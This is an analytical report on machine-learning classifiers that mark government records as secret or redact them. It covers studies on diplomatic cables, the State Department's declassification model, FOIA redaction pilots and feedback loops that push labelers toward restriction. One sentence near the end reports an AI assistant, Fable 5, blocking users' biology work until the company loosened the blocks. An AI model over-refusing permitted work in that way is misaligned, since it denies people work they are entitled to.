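Officials over-mark some subjects much more than others, whether because a guide is vague, a senior person is involved or an office has a habit of it. Suppose all the needless marks in the bottom group fall on 1,750 documents about a border dispute, and officials mark a quarter of those documents. The other 7,000 documents have no needless marks, and the average for the whole group is still 5 percent. A classifier that recognizes the subject will score the dispute documents at about 0.25 and the rest at about 0.001.

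The labeler now over-labels about 2,800 documents instead of 9,800, so clustering does less damage overall. But it restricts every document about the dispute, even though officials left three quarters of them open.

Clustered noise is also harder to correct. Noise spread evenly across documents raises every score without changing the order, so a higher threshold can undo it. Here the harmless dispute documents score well above the middle group, in which one document in 25 really is sensitive. Any threshold high enough to leave the dispute documents unmarked would also leave the middle group unmarked, including its 40 sensitive documents. Developers would need a separate estimate of over-marking for each subject, but nobody has a reliable estimate even for the government as a whole.

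### A million diplomatic cables

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016), the first large test on real government marks, shows how such patterns get into a classifier. The team used 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s. Officials had marked about 38 percent of them Unclassified, 29 percent Limited Official Use, 28 percent Confidential and 6 percent Secret. The team gave its models only what a person would know before sending a cable, such as the message, subject line, keywords, sender and recipient. The final system combined the weighted votes of seven standard models that worked from word counts.

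Officials marked almost 15 percent of cables about Middle Eastern countries Secret, but only about 2 percent of those about Latin America. Of the 7,156 cables with a keyword reserved for the most senior officials' communications, 87 percent were Secret. Some of this surely reflected real danger, since Washington and Moscow were competing intensely in the Middle East. But a classifier that treats a region or a senior sender as a sign of secrecy also picks up any habit of over-marking those cables, and no one can distinguish that habit from real danger using the marks alone.

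The results depended heavily on which marks counted as sensitive:

| Counted as sensitive | Counted as open | Sensitive cables found | Share of flagged cables that were open | Share of open cables flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Official Use, Confidential, Secret | Unclassified | 90% | 11% | 19% |
| Confidential, Secret | Unclassified, Limited Official Use | 78% | 16% | 8% |
| Secret | All others | 62% | 20% | 1% |
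| Confidential, Secret | Unclassified (Limited Official Use left out) | 92% | 7% | 6% |

In the first row, the study's best-known result, the system found 90 percent of classified cables with under 11 percent false positives. The false-positive figure is the share of flagged cables that officials had left Unclassified. The system flagged about 19 percent of all Unclassified cables, or roughly 70,000. Precision was high mainly because more than 60 percent of the collection carried one of the three restrictive marks. With the same error rates and a base rate of 2 percent, more than nine in ten flagged documents would be harmless. In the third row, the system missed 38 percent of Secret cables but was still about 97 percent accurate because they were rare.

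Much of the error came from cables marked Limited Official Use. The executive orders of the time defined Secret and Confidential by the damage that disclosure could do, but Limited Official Use had no such definition, and Souza and colleagues could not reliably distinguish the cables that carried it. When they left those cables out, the share of Unclassified cables that the system flagged fell from 19 to 6 percent. Dropping any middle category, even a well-defined one, would have produced part of that improvement, because the remaining cables differ more in sensitivity.

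### When the classifier and the officials disagree

Souza and colleagues then looked at the errors. Hundreds of the Unclassified cables that the system scored as most likely to be classified had the wrong level in the database. One reported Japanese sensitivity about American inspections of nuclear facilities, and its own text showed that it had been Confidential. Others had arrived as Secret and were forwarded to another post as Unclassified. Experts with security clearances also judged some correctly recorded Unclassified cables to have been highly sensitive, including one that relayed what an informant in Cyprus said about the kidnapping of the president's son.

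These marks were all too low. The study also reports many cases of overclassification but describes few of them. One Secret cable shown in the paper only confirms a hotel booking near Cairo for two visitors. The mark looks needless, but Souza and colleagues point out that such a traveler might have been on a sensitive mission, which no classifier could learn from the booking.

Two experts reread the misclassified cables without seeing the marks, and tended to agree with the algorithm about which ones had contained sensitive information. The paper does not report how many they read or how often they agreed with each other. More importantly, the experts saw only cables on which the algorithm and the officials disagreed. If officials had over-marked most cables on a subject, the algorithm would have learned to do the same, and the experts would not have seen those shared mistakes.

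Souza and colleagues conclude that the consistency of a classifier's labels limits how accurate it can be. Suppose officials mark 70 percent of a certain kind of cable Secret and leave the rest open, with nothing in the text to explain the difference. A classifier does best by predicting "Secret" for every such cable, but it will then match the officials' labels only 70 percent of the time.

This limits how closely a classifier can agree with the officials, but the classifier can sometimes be more accurate than they were. If officials needlessly mark a random 5 percent of harmless documents, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will leave those documents open, correcting the mistakes. It loses that advantage when the threshold is very low, or when officials needlessly mark most documents of one kind.

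### Markings left in the text

In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks to measure how much leftover markings inflate a classifier's accuracy. They removed letter codes at the start of paragraphs, such as (S) for Secret, sentences stating a cable's classification, and standard distribution notices. A simple word-based model was 99.0 percent accurate on the raw cables and 86.3 percent accurate on a cleaned set of 16,000. The markings probably explain most of the drop, but they may not explain all of it, because the cleaned set also had a deliberately balanced mix of sensitive and other cables.

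Souza and colleagues dropped database fields that officials filled in after writing a cable, but they don't describe removing marks from the message itself. The system may have caught the mislabeled cable about Japan partly from the word "Confidential" in its text. The system's overall accuracy was 87 percent, close to what Zainab and colleagues found after cleaning their data, so such marks were probably uncommon in the cables.

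The doubt is greater for a 2024 collection of 2,450 declassified documents that Bass, Albanese and Zampieri drew from the Digital National Security Archive for *DISC*. Their best models scored 0.98 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall when separating classified from unclassified documents. They too do not describe removing markings. Gelbard and Hamilton reached 0.75 on the same collection, but the two scores are not directly comparable because Gelbard and Hamilton dealt with leftover markings and also had to tell classification levels apart.

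Removing marks completely is difficult. Sariçiçek and Dener (2026), in *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, replaced them with a neutral placeholder and measured which words influenced the model. The placeholder made the model more likely to predict "Confidential", presumably because its position showed where a mark had been. In their second collection, the word "declassified" pushed the model toward "Secret". That word is useless for classifying a new document, since people call a document declassified only after its secrecy has ended.

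A classifier can also use subject matter as a shortcut, and removing the markings doesn't prevent this. In Bass and colleagues' collection, 84 percent of the documents about China were Secret or Top Secret, compared with 35 percent of those about Afghanistan. A program that labeled everything about China or the Philippines classified and everything about Afghanistan unclassified would be right 68 percent of the time.

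### What recent tests count as correct

All the recent tests score models against the original marks, though the researchers differ in how much they doubt those marks. Gelbard and Hamilton, sponsored by the Air Force's AI accelerator program, are cautious about the marks but still use them as the answer key. They emphasize the share of Top Secret documents found, on which DeBERTa, a language-processing model, did better than older methods with similar overall accuracy. Zainab and colleagues, by contrast, call official marks a uniquely reliable source of truth.

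Researchers disagree on what the marks mean. Zainab and colleagues count Limited Official Use as sensitive but For Official Use Only as harmless, although neither is a classification level. Sariçiçek and Dener left Limited Official Use out of their main test. When they included it as unclassified, accuracy on their WikiLeaks cables rose from about 95 to 97 percent. A classifier trained on one study's labels would therefore restrict documents that are labeled harmless in another.

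Bass and colleagues did question an official mark, but on weak grounds. Their model flagged a short text about Taiwan's air defenses that officials had left unclassified. They judged the model correct because military capabilities are considered classified and a 2023 leak had exposed secret assessments of the same subject. But a subject can have secret documents without every document about it being secret. If testers count such cases as officials' mistakes, a model that restricts everything on a military subject will look more accurate than it is.

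Zainab and colleagues state that a missed secret is much worse than a false alarm, yet their best model, BERT, made more misses than false alarms. Based on their published precision and recall, it missed about 1,120 sensitive cables and over-labeled about 610. If a miss is penalized 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, a lower threshold would almost certainly reduce the total penalty as measured against the marks. It would also restrict more documents, and the number of harmless ones among them would depend on how many of the marks were needless.

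Sariçiçek and Dener set their thresholds to balance precision and recall, so they did not penalize missed secrets much more heavily than false alarms. Their system was right about 96 percent of the time on 9,005 WikiLeaks cables and 92 percent on 24,706 historical foreign-policy documents. On the cables, it lowered 15 of 66 Secret documents to Confidential but raised only 3 of 304 Confidential documents to Secret. On the historical documents, it raised 10 percent of Confidential documents to Secret and lowered only 2 percent of Secret ones to Confidential. Secret was a rare label in the first collection and the most common in the second, so the model may have favored whichever label officials used most. If an agency trained a labeler on an archive full of Secret documents, the labeler could also mark the agency's everyday email too high.

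The same system was also unstable. Sariçiçek and Dener trained it three times with different random starting points, and its accuracy on the historical documents ranged from 71 to 94 percent. The worst version had performed about as well as the others on the validation data. They averaged the three versions to reduce the instability.

They also fine-tuned three language models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (14 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). In the main test, none of them labeled more than 57 percent of the WikiLeaks cables correctly. A program that always answered "Unclassified" would have beaten all three, because about 59 percent of the cables were Unclassified. The best later variant reached 64 percent.

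Sariçiçek and Dener's evidence does not support their broad conclusion that models built to generate text are poorly suited to choosing among fixed labels. They used small models that were already old by 2026, compressed them to save memory, and wrote instructions that listed the levels without defining them. They also cite work by Han and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model from the Llama family on WikiLeaks documents and reached 98 to 99 percent after adding artificial Secret examples. The tasks may differ in difficulty, but a gap that large suggests the training method mattered a great deal.

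### A classifier that had never seen ordinary text

A classifier trained on correct labels can still over-mark documents if its training data contain too few kinds of harmless document. In *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention*, Hart, Manadhata and Johnson studied this problem at the security company Symantec in 2011. To build software that would stop confidential documents from leaving a company, they first trained a standard classifier on a company's secret and public documents. According to Sariçiçek and Dener's review of the research, this first version wrongly flagged 87.2 percent of documents from outside the company as secret.

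Each classifier gave every word it knew a weight and scored a document by adding those weights to a fixed starting value. Common words such as "policy" and "procedure" could count strongly toward secrecy just because they were frequent in the secret files and rare in the public ones. If a document had few known words, its score was close to the starting value, which leaned toward "secret" in 40 percent of the classifiers. Hart and colleagues asked whether an organization can describe what is not secret.

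To fix this, they first added 10,000 Wikipedia articles to the training data as examples of non-secret text. This made the classifier miss more secrets, so they moved its threshold partway back. A second classifier then measured the share of a document's vocabulary that appeared in none of the known secret documents. For the military contractor DynCorp, this share averaged 54 percent in secret documents and 96 percent in outside text. The final system missed 1.6 percent of secret documents. It wrongly flagged 0.46 percent of the companies' own public documents and almost no outside documents.

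The collections were small and partly artificial. The DynCorp collection had 23 leaked documents, and the "secret" Google documents were public blog posts about its products. The vocabulary test has an obvious weakness, since the first documents about a new secret project will use new words. Hart and colleagues list that case as an open problem. They also list labeling documents for use inside an organization, which is most of what a government labeler would do.

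Government archives also lack ordinary text. Archivists kept State Department cables on subjects such as politics and military affairs but discarded many about visas, personnel and finance. A labeler trained on the surviving cables would have seen few routine administrative messages, although an agency produces them every day. Adding routine messages that are reliably harmless would take less work than rechecking old Secret marks, and would address a different cause of over-labeling.

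### Where better labels could come from

Several officials could label the same documents without seeing the original marks or each other's answers. In 2016, Souza and colleagues had seen no controlled experiment on how far officials agree about what to classify, and they called for double-blind tests. The closest they found was the review of Hillary Clinton's emails as secretary of state. Reviewers judged that 6.9 percent of the emails held classified information that Clinton and her aides had not treated as classified. But the review could not show disagreement in the other direction, because it left out the messages that the same people had marked and sent over secure systems.

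A proper test would allow for agreement by chance. If two reviewers each restrict 10 percent of documents at random, they will agree on 82 percent of the documents, mostly by leaving them open. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest difference possible. If the reviewers actually agree on 91 percent, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

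Repeated review can reduce random noise enough to make a low threshold usable. Suppose each of three reviewers independently restricts 5 percent of harmless documents. A majority would then restrict only about 0.7 percent of them, just below the threshold of 0.01. The bottom group would score about 0.008 and stay unrestricted.

Majority voting does not correct a habit that reviewers share. If each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of restricting any harmless document about the border dispute, a majority will vote to restrict about 65 percent of such documents. High agreement can therefore mean that everyone learned the same bad rule. A useful panel would include people from other agencies who need the information, and would have to name the harm that each restriction prevents.

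Later release decisions take less work to collect, because agencies have already made them, but an agency may release a record only because its information is no longer sensitive. All the documents in Bass and colleagues' collection are now unclassified, so treating release as proof of a needless mark would count every original Secret mark as an error. Their format records the date of each change in a document's status. These dates help because a release soon after the original decision is better evidence against the mark than one decades later.

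Continued withholding is also ambiguous, because records are withheld for different reasons. Souza and colleagues found that officials had originally marked about 5 percent of the released cables Secret and about the same share of the withheld ones, because many withheld cables contained personal information rather than national security secrets. A developer who used "withheld" as the label would train the classifier on both standards at once. Information that the government has already released elsewhere is a clearer example of harmless material, and Lawfare suggests that AI could point it out to declassification reviewers. Developers would still need to check that the new document does not combine it with something secret.

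Written guides could give a labeler a reason for each mark as well as an example of one. Gelbard and Hamilton propose building them into training, possibly with a system that looks up relevant guidance for each document. If a Secret paragraph matched no entry in the guide in force when the paragraph was written, developers could send it for blind review before training on it. A vague entry would match too many paragraphs, as with the guide that told diplomats to protect anything that might inflame emotions. Blind review would help find such entries, because if reviewers apply the same entry to the same paragraph and disagree, the agency probably needs to fix the wording.

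## How has a deliberately cautious model performed in government record review?

Since 2023 the State Department has used a classifier to help decide which old diplomatic cables to declassify. It learned from officials' past decisions, so it may also have learned to withhold cables needlessly. Its designers let it err toward withholding, but they also had people check every cable it marked for withholding. In its first full year, the model's caution therefore took up reviewers' time but probably kept few harmless cables secret. This arrangement requires enough reviewers to do the checking, and AI redaction of public records gives them far more to check on each page.

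### Training on one year, testing on the next

Classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless an agency reviews them and claims an exemption. The State Department reviews more than 100,000 cables a year and expects that number to exceed 650,000 by 2030. Jeffery Charlston, the chief of the review program, described how the program was responding to that growth in an article for the American Historical Association (2023).

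The pilot began in October 2022. Data scientists trained the classifier on decisions that reviewers had made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996, and compared its output with reviewers' 2022 decisions on cables from 1997. In March 2023, reviewers read a sample of cables from 1998, and the team retrained the model to account for new topics and current sensitivities. The model then sorted all 121,536 classified cables from 1998 in 20 minutes. It cleared 72,891 (60 percent), marked 1,427 (1 percent) for continued secrecy and referred the other 47,218 (39 percent) to human reviewers. Cleared cables did not always become public, because the model assessed only whether State had a reason to withhold them. If a cable contained another agency's secrets, that agency also had to decide whether to release it.

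*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), a poster by the department's data scientists, describes how the model sorted cables. It cleared those that scored below 0.10, withheld those above 0.90 and referred the rest. This is the referral rule with two limits, but the team chose the limits to keep test errors at about 1 percent, without first assigning a penalty to each kind of error.

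### What "correct" meant

On the 1997 cables, 99.29 percent of the model's decisions to release and 81.43 percent of its decisions to withhold matched a reviewer's decision. Charlston describes the model as overprotective by design. Matching decisions were counted as correct, so that count would include any needless withholding the model had learned from reviewers.

The two percentages are also hard to compare because reviewers withhold so few cables. They eventually withheld about 2 percent of those from 1998. If 1997 was similar, a program that released everything would have matched the reviewers about 98 percent of the time, so 99.29 percent is only a small improvement. The 81.43 percent is more impressive, because the reviewers would have withheld only about 2 percent of cables picked at random.

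If the 1997 rates had held for 1998, the model would have cleared about 520 cables that reviewers would have withheld, and withheld about 265 that they would have released. Although it was designed to be cautious, it would have made about twice as many errors toward release as toward withholding, because it cleared 51 times as many cables as it withheld. Neither rate covers the cables that the model referred, which were presumably the hardest.

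### Three accuracy figures and two savings

Officials have quoted other figures for the same program. Eric Stein, the deputy assistant secretary in charge, said in October 2023 that the model was "97% as accurate as humans", Federal News Network reported. He added that some of the remaining 3 percent came from poor data rather than review decisions. FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*, a Microsoft-sponsored article, gives a range of 97 to 99 percent for more than 78,000 cables from 1997.

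Withholdings made up about 2 percent of the model's own decisions on the 1998 cables. Combining 99.29 and 81.43 percent in those proportions gives 98.9 percent, which explains the top of that range. To get 97 percent the same way, withholdings would have to make up about 13 percent of the decisions. Stein's figure more likely includes the data problems as errors or comes from a different version of the test.

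The labor savings of 60 and 80 percent come from different stages. When Charlston wrote, the model had decided 61 percent of the 1998 cables on its first pass, and Charlston put the saving at over 60 percent even with the data scientists' time included. After retraining, the model referred far fewer cables to people. The 80 percent figure comes from the end of the process, when people had decided only 20 percent of the cables.

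Reviewers may save less than the 80 percent of their time that Stehle and colleagues claim, because the 80 percent cut is in the number of cables they read. If a cable that needs a person takes twice as long to read as an easy one, skipping the easy 80 percent saves only two thirds of reviewers' time. The department spent about $400,000 developing and training the model, which is little compared with the cost of hiring enough reviewers for 650,000 cables a year.

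### What people found when they checked

Reviewers read every cable that the model wanted to withhold and a random sample of those it had cleared. The team used the first round of checks to retrain the model, and then reviewers checked again:

| Model's decision | Share of cables, first pass | Reviewers agreed | Share after retraining | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 60% | 99.9% of 1,587 checked | 91% | 99.5% of 2,037 checked |
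| Withhold | 1% | 86.9% of 1,427 checked | 1% | 58.1% of 405 checked |
| Refer to a person | 39% | | 8% | |

In the first round, reviewers disagreed with about 187 of the 1,427 withholdings. Without human review, those cables would have stayed secret for no reason a reviewer could see. Because people checked them, the only harm was extra reading time. As long as people read every withheld cable, a score of 0.95 has the same effect as a score of 0.5, because both send the cable to a person. If reviewers are also willing to overrule the model, the low accuracy of its withholdings does little damage.

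Stehle and colleagues traced the 58.1 percent in the second round to a misreading of the declassification guidance. They report that the problem went away after the department reinforced the policy with its reviewers. Presumably the reviewers had been releasing cables that the policy told them to withhold, so the model's decisions had been closer to the policy than theirs. Low agreement between a model and a reviewer can therefore result from errors by either one.

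Even though reviewers agreed with 99.5 percent of the release decisions they checked, the process may have missed about one in six of the cables that reviewers would have kept secret. The department accepted the model's decision to release about 97,000 cables. If reviewers would have withheld 0.5 percent of those, the process missed nearly 500, compared with the roughly 2,400 that people did withhold. This estimate rests on only about ten disagreements in the sample, so the true share missed could easily be a tenth or a quarter.

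Whether that is too many depends on the penalty ratio. In the earlier example of referral, with a ratio of 99 and a review penalty of 0.2, people should read any document with more than about a 0.2 percent chance of being sensitive. The average cleared cable had a 0.5 percent chance, so by those numbers people should have read them all. Accepting the model's releases makes sense, on average, if the ratio is below about 40, which is plausible for 25-year-old cables. Charlston also credits the program's success partly to a willingness to take reasonable risks. Overall, the process was less cautious than the word "overprotective" implies.

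### If the checks stopped

Without any human review of withholdings, the direct loss would have been only 187 of 121,536 cables. Needless closure of the referred cables is a much bigger risk. If the department had withheld everything the model did not clear on its first pass, it would have closed 48,645 cables, about 95 percent of them needlessly by its own reviewers' standard. Even after retraining, it would have closed about 10,900, at least 70 percent of them needlessly.

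An agency could start exempting records from declassification whenever the model is uncertain, without ever deciding on that policy. Under the 25-year rule, a classified record that nobody reviews in time loses its protection, and Stehle and colleagues describe missing the annual deadline as a national security risk. With too few reviewers, the department would have to either exempt the uncertain cables or let them lose their classification. Officials who risk more by releasing too much than by withholding too much would probably exempt them. The pressure will grow, because if people still have to read 20 percent of the cables in 2030, they will have about 130,000 to read, more than the entire 1998 collection.

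The program expanded quickly at first. By June 2024 its model had processed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), which also said that humans would "always be in the loop". The department was also testing a model on other kinds of files, though Stein had warned that the technology performs less well on PDFs, photos and videos, which lack the uniform structure of cables.

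Since then the program has lost its main outside audience, the Historical Advisory Committee, a group of scholars whom State used to brief on its efforts to make declassification review more efficient. The Office of the Historian's *Advisory Committee on Historical Diplomatic Documentation December 9-10, 2024* (2024) records that officials described a reorganization of the office that runs the cable program, and that the department's historians reported plans to speed up their own declassification work with AI. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) reported that President Trump dismissed all nine committee members in late April 2025.

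The department then cancelled the committee's June meeting, according to PolicyRisk's *Diplomatic History Committee Meeting Abruptly Canceled* (2025). PolicyRisk's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025) records that the department also cancelled the September and December meetings and had not decided whether to hold the March 2026 meeting. The American Historical Association pointed out that a committee without members cannot carry out its legal duty to advise on declassification. In August 2025 the Secretary of State also gave management of the committee to the head of the Bureau of Administration, according to PolicyRisk's *State Dept Hands Off Historical Docs Committee Management Duties* (2025). That bureau runs the cable program, so any new committee would answer to officials whose work it is supposed to examine.

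Federal staff cuts have left fewer people for records work across the government, but little is public about the cable program's staffing or error rates since 2024. It is therefore unclear whether reviewers still read every cable that the model marks for withholding.

### Do reviewers overrule the software?

Human checks limit over-labeling only if reviewers reject bad suggestions. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis tested this with real internal British government documents in a 2020 experiment, reported in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*. They recruited eight people who knew freedom of information law but were not professional reviewers. Each participant read three batches of 20 documents, looking for personal information and material that could harm international relations. Every batch contained five sensitive documents.

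The participants had no help with one batch. For another, they saw suggestions from a simulated classifier that caught three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the fifteen harmless ones. For the third, the suggestions always matched an expert reviewer's judgment.

| Suggestions | Sensitive documents caught | Harmless documents restricted | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
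| None | 33% | 32% | 151 |
| Imperfect | 58% | 20% | 260 |
| Always matching the expert | 85% | 23% | 244 |

Without help, the participants did no better than chance, restricting harmless documents about as often as sensitive ones. Even imperfect suggestions improved their accuracy and raised their reading speed by 72 percent. But flawless suggestions reduced over-labeling no more than imperfect ones did. Participants still restricted 23 percent of the harmless documents that the software had correctly labeled harmless. Some of this may be reasonable disagreement, since the "correct" answer came from a single expert. In earlier work by the same team, pairs of experts who judged 150 documents had a kappa of 0.55, only slightly more than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

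The results show less clearly how far participants deferred to wrong suggestions. The imperfect classifier caught 60 percent of the sensitive documents and restricted 20 percent of the harmless ones. Participants who used it had almost identical results on average, as they would if they had copied it. But individual participants caught anywhere from 40 to 80 percent of the sensitive documents, so not all of them simply accepted its suggestions. They agreed with the classifier somewhat more often when it displayed high confidence, though no two confidence levels differed significantly.

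Rejecting a false alarm seems to take extra effort. When participants judged a document harmless despite a "sensitive" flag, they read 16 percent more slowly than when they reviewed harmless documents without help. Overruling a "not sensitive" suggestion slowed them by only 3 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant with eight participants, but the pattern makes sense because a reviewer who finds nothing sensitive in a flagged document will want to look again.

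A hurried reviewer might therefore prefer to accept flags. The experiment discouraged this by asking participants to highlight the sensitive text before agreeing that a document was sensitive. Partly for that reason, participants were no quicker when they accepted a flag (165 words per minute on average) than when they rejected one (188). If a tool has already marked the redactions, the reviewer can skip the highlighting and may need only a click to approve them.

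McDonald and colleagues also warned in *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) that a classifier that wrongly associates an ethnic group with terrorism could close a disproportionate share of the records about that group. They proposed monitoring the classifier's suggestions for skewed patterns, which a reviewer reading one document at a time is unlikely to notice.

### Advice, facts and drafts

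Answering freedom of information requests requires finer judgments than deciding whether to release a whole cable. One exemption in the American law lets agencies withhold internal advice given before a decision, so that staff can speak frankly, but usually not the facts in the same document. Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, tested whether a classifier could find such advice paragraph by paragraph.

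When trained and tested on labels from the same reviewer, the classifier achieved an F1 score of between 70 and 83 percent. If its precision and recall had been equal, between 17 and 30 percent of the text it flagged would have been releasable, and it would have missed the same share of the exempt text. It performed worse when the labels came from a different reviewer, or when the records came from a different official's files or covered new topics. Whether text can be released also depends on information outside the document, such as whether release would cause foreseeable harm.

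Baron and colleagues explain that reviewers care much more about finding all exempt material than about avoiding needless flags. An agency would probably follow this preference and lower the classifier's threshold rather than tune it for equal errors, so more releasable text would be flagged. To keep the task manageable, Baron and colleagues also labeled final versions of documents in their test data as if they were drafts. An agency that trained a classifier on those labels without correcting them would teach it to withhold statements that the government had already made public.

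Software could also reduce withholding. Reviewers short of time often decide on a whole document at first and go through it paragraph by paragraph only if the requester appeals. A classifier can check every paragraph the first time, with almost no extra work, and point out the factual ones that the agency should release. Whether a classifier increases or reduces disclosure depends largely on which of these tasks an agency uses it for.

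### Eleven redactions a page

Yildirim reported in September 2026 that the agencies adopting AI redaction hope to cut long waits and that employees will still review the software's recommendations. A transparency expert at the University of Florida told the Washington Post that AI could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy." In *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, Dent (2026) likewise raised the possibility that agencies would withhold even more.

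Human redaction sets a low standard. When the government released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Representative Jamie Raskin complained of "tons of completely unnecessary redactions", while other passages exposed information about victims. Better software could reduce both errors. The concern is that agencies will judge it mainly by what it fails to redact, since exposing a victim is more likely to cause a scandal than an unnecessary redaction is.

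The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) pilot gives some support to that fear. HHS says the system explains every decision, but its main evidence of accuracy is that reviewers found no personal details left unredacted, which would also be true of a system that blacked out every word.

Checking each suggestion, as HHS requires, is also a much larger job than it was at State, where people had to read 1,427 proposed withholdings from a year of cables. At five seconds each, checking the HHS system's 148,813 redactions would take one analyst more than 200 hours, or about five working weeks. Approving a page at a time would be faster, but analysts would then be less likely to notice one unnecessary redaction among eleven.

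Agencies are under pressure to process FOIA requests quickly. *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, by the media lawyer Adam Marshall for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that they received a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, about a million more than a decade earlier, and that the backlog reached a new high in fiscal year 2025. An advisory subcommittee asked the Justice Department in 2024 to issue guidance on using AI for these requests, but the department had not done so by the end of September 2026. The White House budget office requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, but its 2025 memo does not list processing FOIA requests among the uses it presumes to be high-impact.

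Marshall proposes that agencies test whether each tool gets more releasable information to the public, and faster. HHS has published figures for speed, but not for how often its analysts reject a suggested redaction. At State, that kind of figure revealed 187 needless withholdings.

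## Why do restrictions accumulate once a labeler is in use?

A labeler can restrict a growing share of documents even if nobody changes its threshold. Complaints about leaks may push it toward restriction, one passage wrongly marked sensitive can restrict a whole long document, new documents inherit labels from old ones, and retraining can turn past mistakes into training data. Documentation from Microsoft and Google shows that current products apply the highest matching label and rarely let software lower one, and that Microsoft's AI tools pass labels on to new text. The documentation gives no figures for how many needless labels result. The evidence for the effects of one-sided feedback and retraining on labelers is so far only theoretical.

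### Leaks get reported and needless restrictions don't

If a labeler fails to restrict a secret and it leaks, someone will probably complain, and the developers will adjust the labeler. A needless restriction usually goes unnoticed, whether a labeler or an official applied it, so developers mostly hear about missing restrictions.

Computer scientists study the problem as "apple tasting". A learner sees apples one at a time and must taste each one or throw it away. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only if it tastes it. For a labeler, leaving a document open is like tasting an apple, and restricting it is like throwing the apple away. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long first analyzed the problem in 1992, and *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi et al., 2023) extended their results.

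Helmbold and colleagues put a limit on the damage from the missing feedback. Take a learner that gets the right answer after every decision, and suppose that over *T* apples it tastes at most *A* rotten ones and discards at most *B* good ones. They showed how to convert it into a learner that gets answers only for tasted apples and makes, on average, at most

*A* + 2√(*TB*)

mistakes. With 10,000 documents and at most ten mistakes of each kind, the limit rises from 20 to about 642. The part that grows with the number of documents depends on *B*, the over-labeling errors, which are the ones that nobody reports.

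The labeler's starting point also matters. Raman and colleagues compare two tasks that can each be learned with at most one mistake under full feedback. In the first, every kind of apple is good except one, and a learner that tastes everything finds the exception after a single mistake. In the second, every kind is rotten except one. A learner that discards everything never finds the good kind, and even the best learner's expected mistakes grow with the number of apples. A labeler that begins by restricting nearly everything is in the same position as the learner that discards everything.

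The learner can discover that it is discarding good apples only by tasting some that it expects to be rotten. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that chooses the order of the apples, as an agency could choose the order in which it reviews an archive, but the learner still gets no feedback on the apples it discards. An agency can't publish suspected secrets to see what happens, but it can ask a reviewer to read a random sample of them.

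How fast restrictions build up depends on how the labeler responds to each leak. If many subjects each produce 40 documents a year, and one document in 1,000 is sensitive, a labeler with a penalty ratio of 99 should leave every subject open. But if it closes a subject after one leak, and people notice every leak, it will have closed about a third of the subjects after ten years and more than half after twenty.

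A more careful labeler would close a subject only if the number of leaks per open document rose above 0.01. It would still close about one subject in ten, mostly those with a leak among their first hundred documents. Once a subject is closed, none of its documents stay open, so the labeler gets no new evidence that could lower its estimate of the leak rate.

Feedback can also make a labeler less restrictive. When a Microsoft Purview classifier flags an item, reviewers can mark it "Match" or "Not a match", and customers can use the answers to tune the classifier. Those reviewers see false alarms but not the secrets that the classifier scored far too low, so their corrections should make it less restrictive. Users of Anthropic's Fable 5 also knew when they were blocked, and the company soon loosened the blocks on biology. Whether a labeler drifts toward restriction or openness therefore depends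 on which errors people can see, and restricted government documents are among the hardest to see.

### Error rates that miss the restricted documents

One-sided feedback distorts measurement as well as learning. A court finds out whether a defendant would commit another crime only if a judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing this "selective labels" problem for machine learning in 2017. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty in replacing human decisions with AI, since the data for testing the AI come from the human decisions.

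At a penalty ratio of 99, the earlier labeler missed ten secrets and over-labeled 1,060 of 10,000 documents. An agency that counts only reported leaks will find at most ten errors, a rate of 0.1 percent, but the true rate is 10.7 percent. Restricting all 10,000 documents would bring the reported errors to zero, so a vendor whose contract depended on that figure would have a strong reason to lower the threshold for restricting documents.

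The evidence that this bias matters in practice comes from medicine, where doctors often run a definitive test only on patients they already suspect are ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites Corbin and colleagues (2023), who showed that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially bias estimates of its performance.

If one official releases a kind of report that another restricts, the released reports give some indication of whether such reports do harm. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says that Lakkaraju and colleagues used cases on which people disagree to evaluate models. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies the problem with several decision-makers and more than two possible labels, which is closer to a scale from Public to Top Secret.

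If everyone restricts a certain kind of document, a model can only estimate the effects of releasing it by extrapolating from other kinds, and nobody can check the estimate against outcomes. An agency that replaced hundreds of inconsistent officials with one consistent labeler would lose much of the disagreement that could expose needless restrictions.

### One false mark can restrict a whole document

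A document is normally marked at least as high as its most sensitive part. *Automating Derivative Classification in Multi-Level Secure Documents* (Amack, 2014) describes a prototype design that marks each paragraph according to an electronic classification guide. In Amack's sample guide, the length of a deployment is Secret, so a document that mentions it anywhere must be at least Secret.

Long documents give a labeler more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless paragraph has a probability *f* of getting a false mark, and the errors are independent, a harmless document with *k* paragraphs is over-labeled with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With *f* at 1 percent, the results are:

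| Paragraphs | Over-labeled if one mark is enough | Over-labeled if two marks are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
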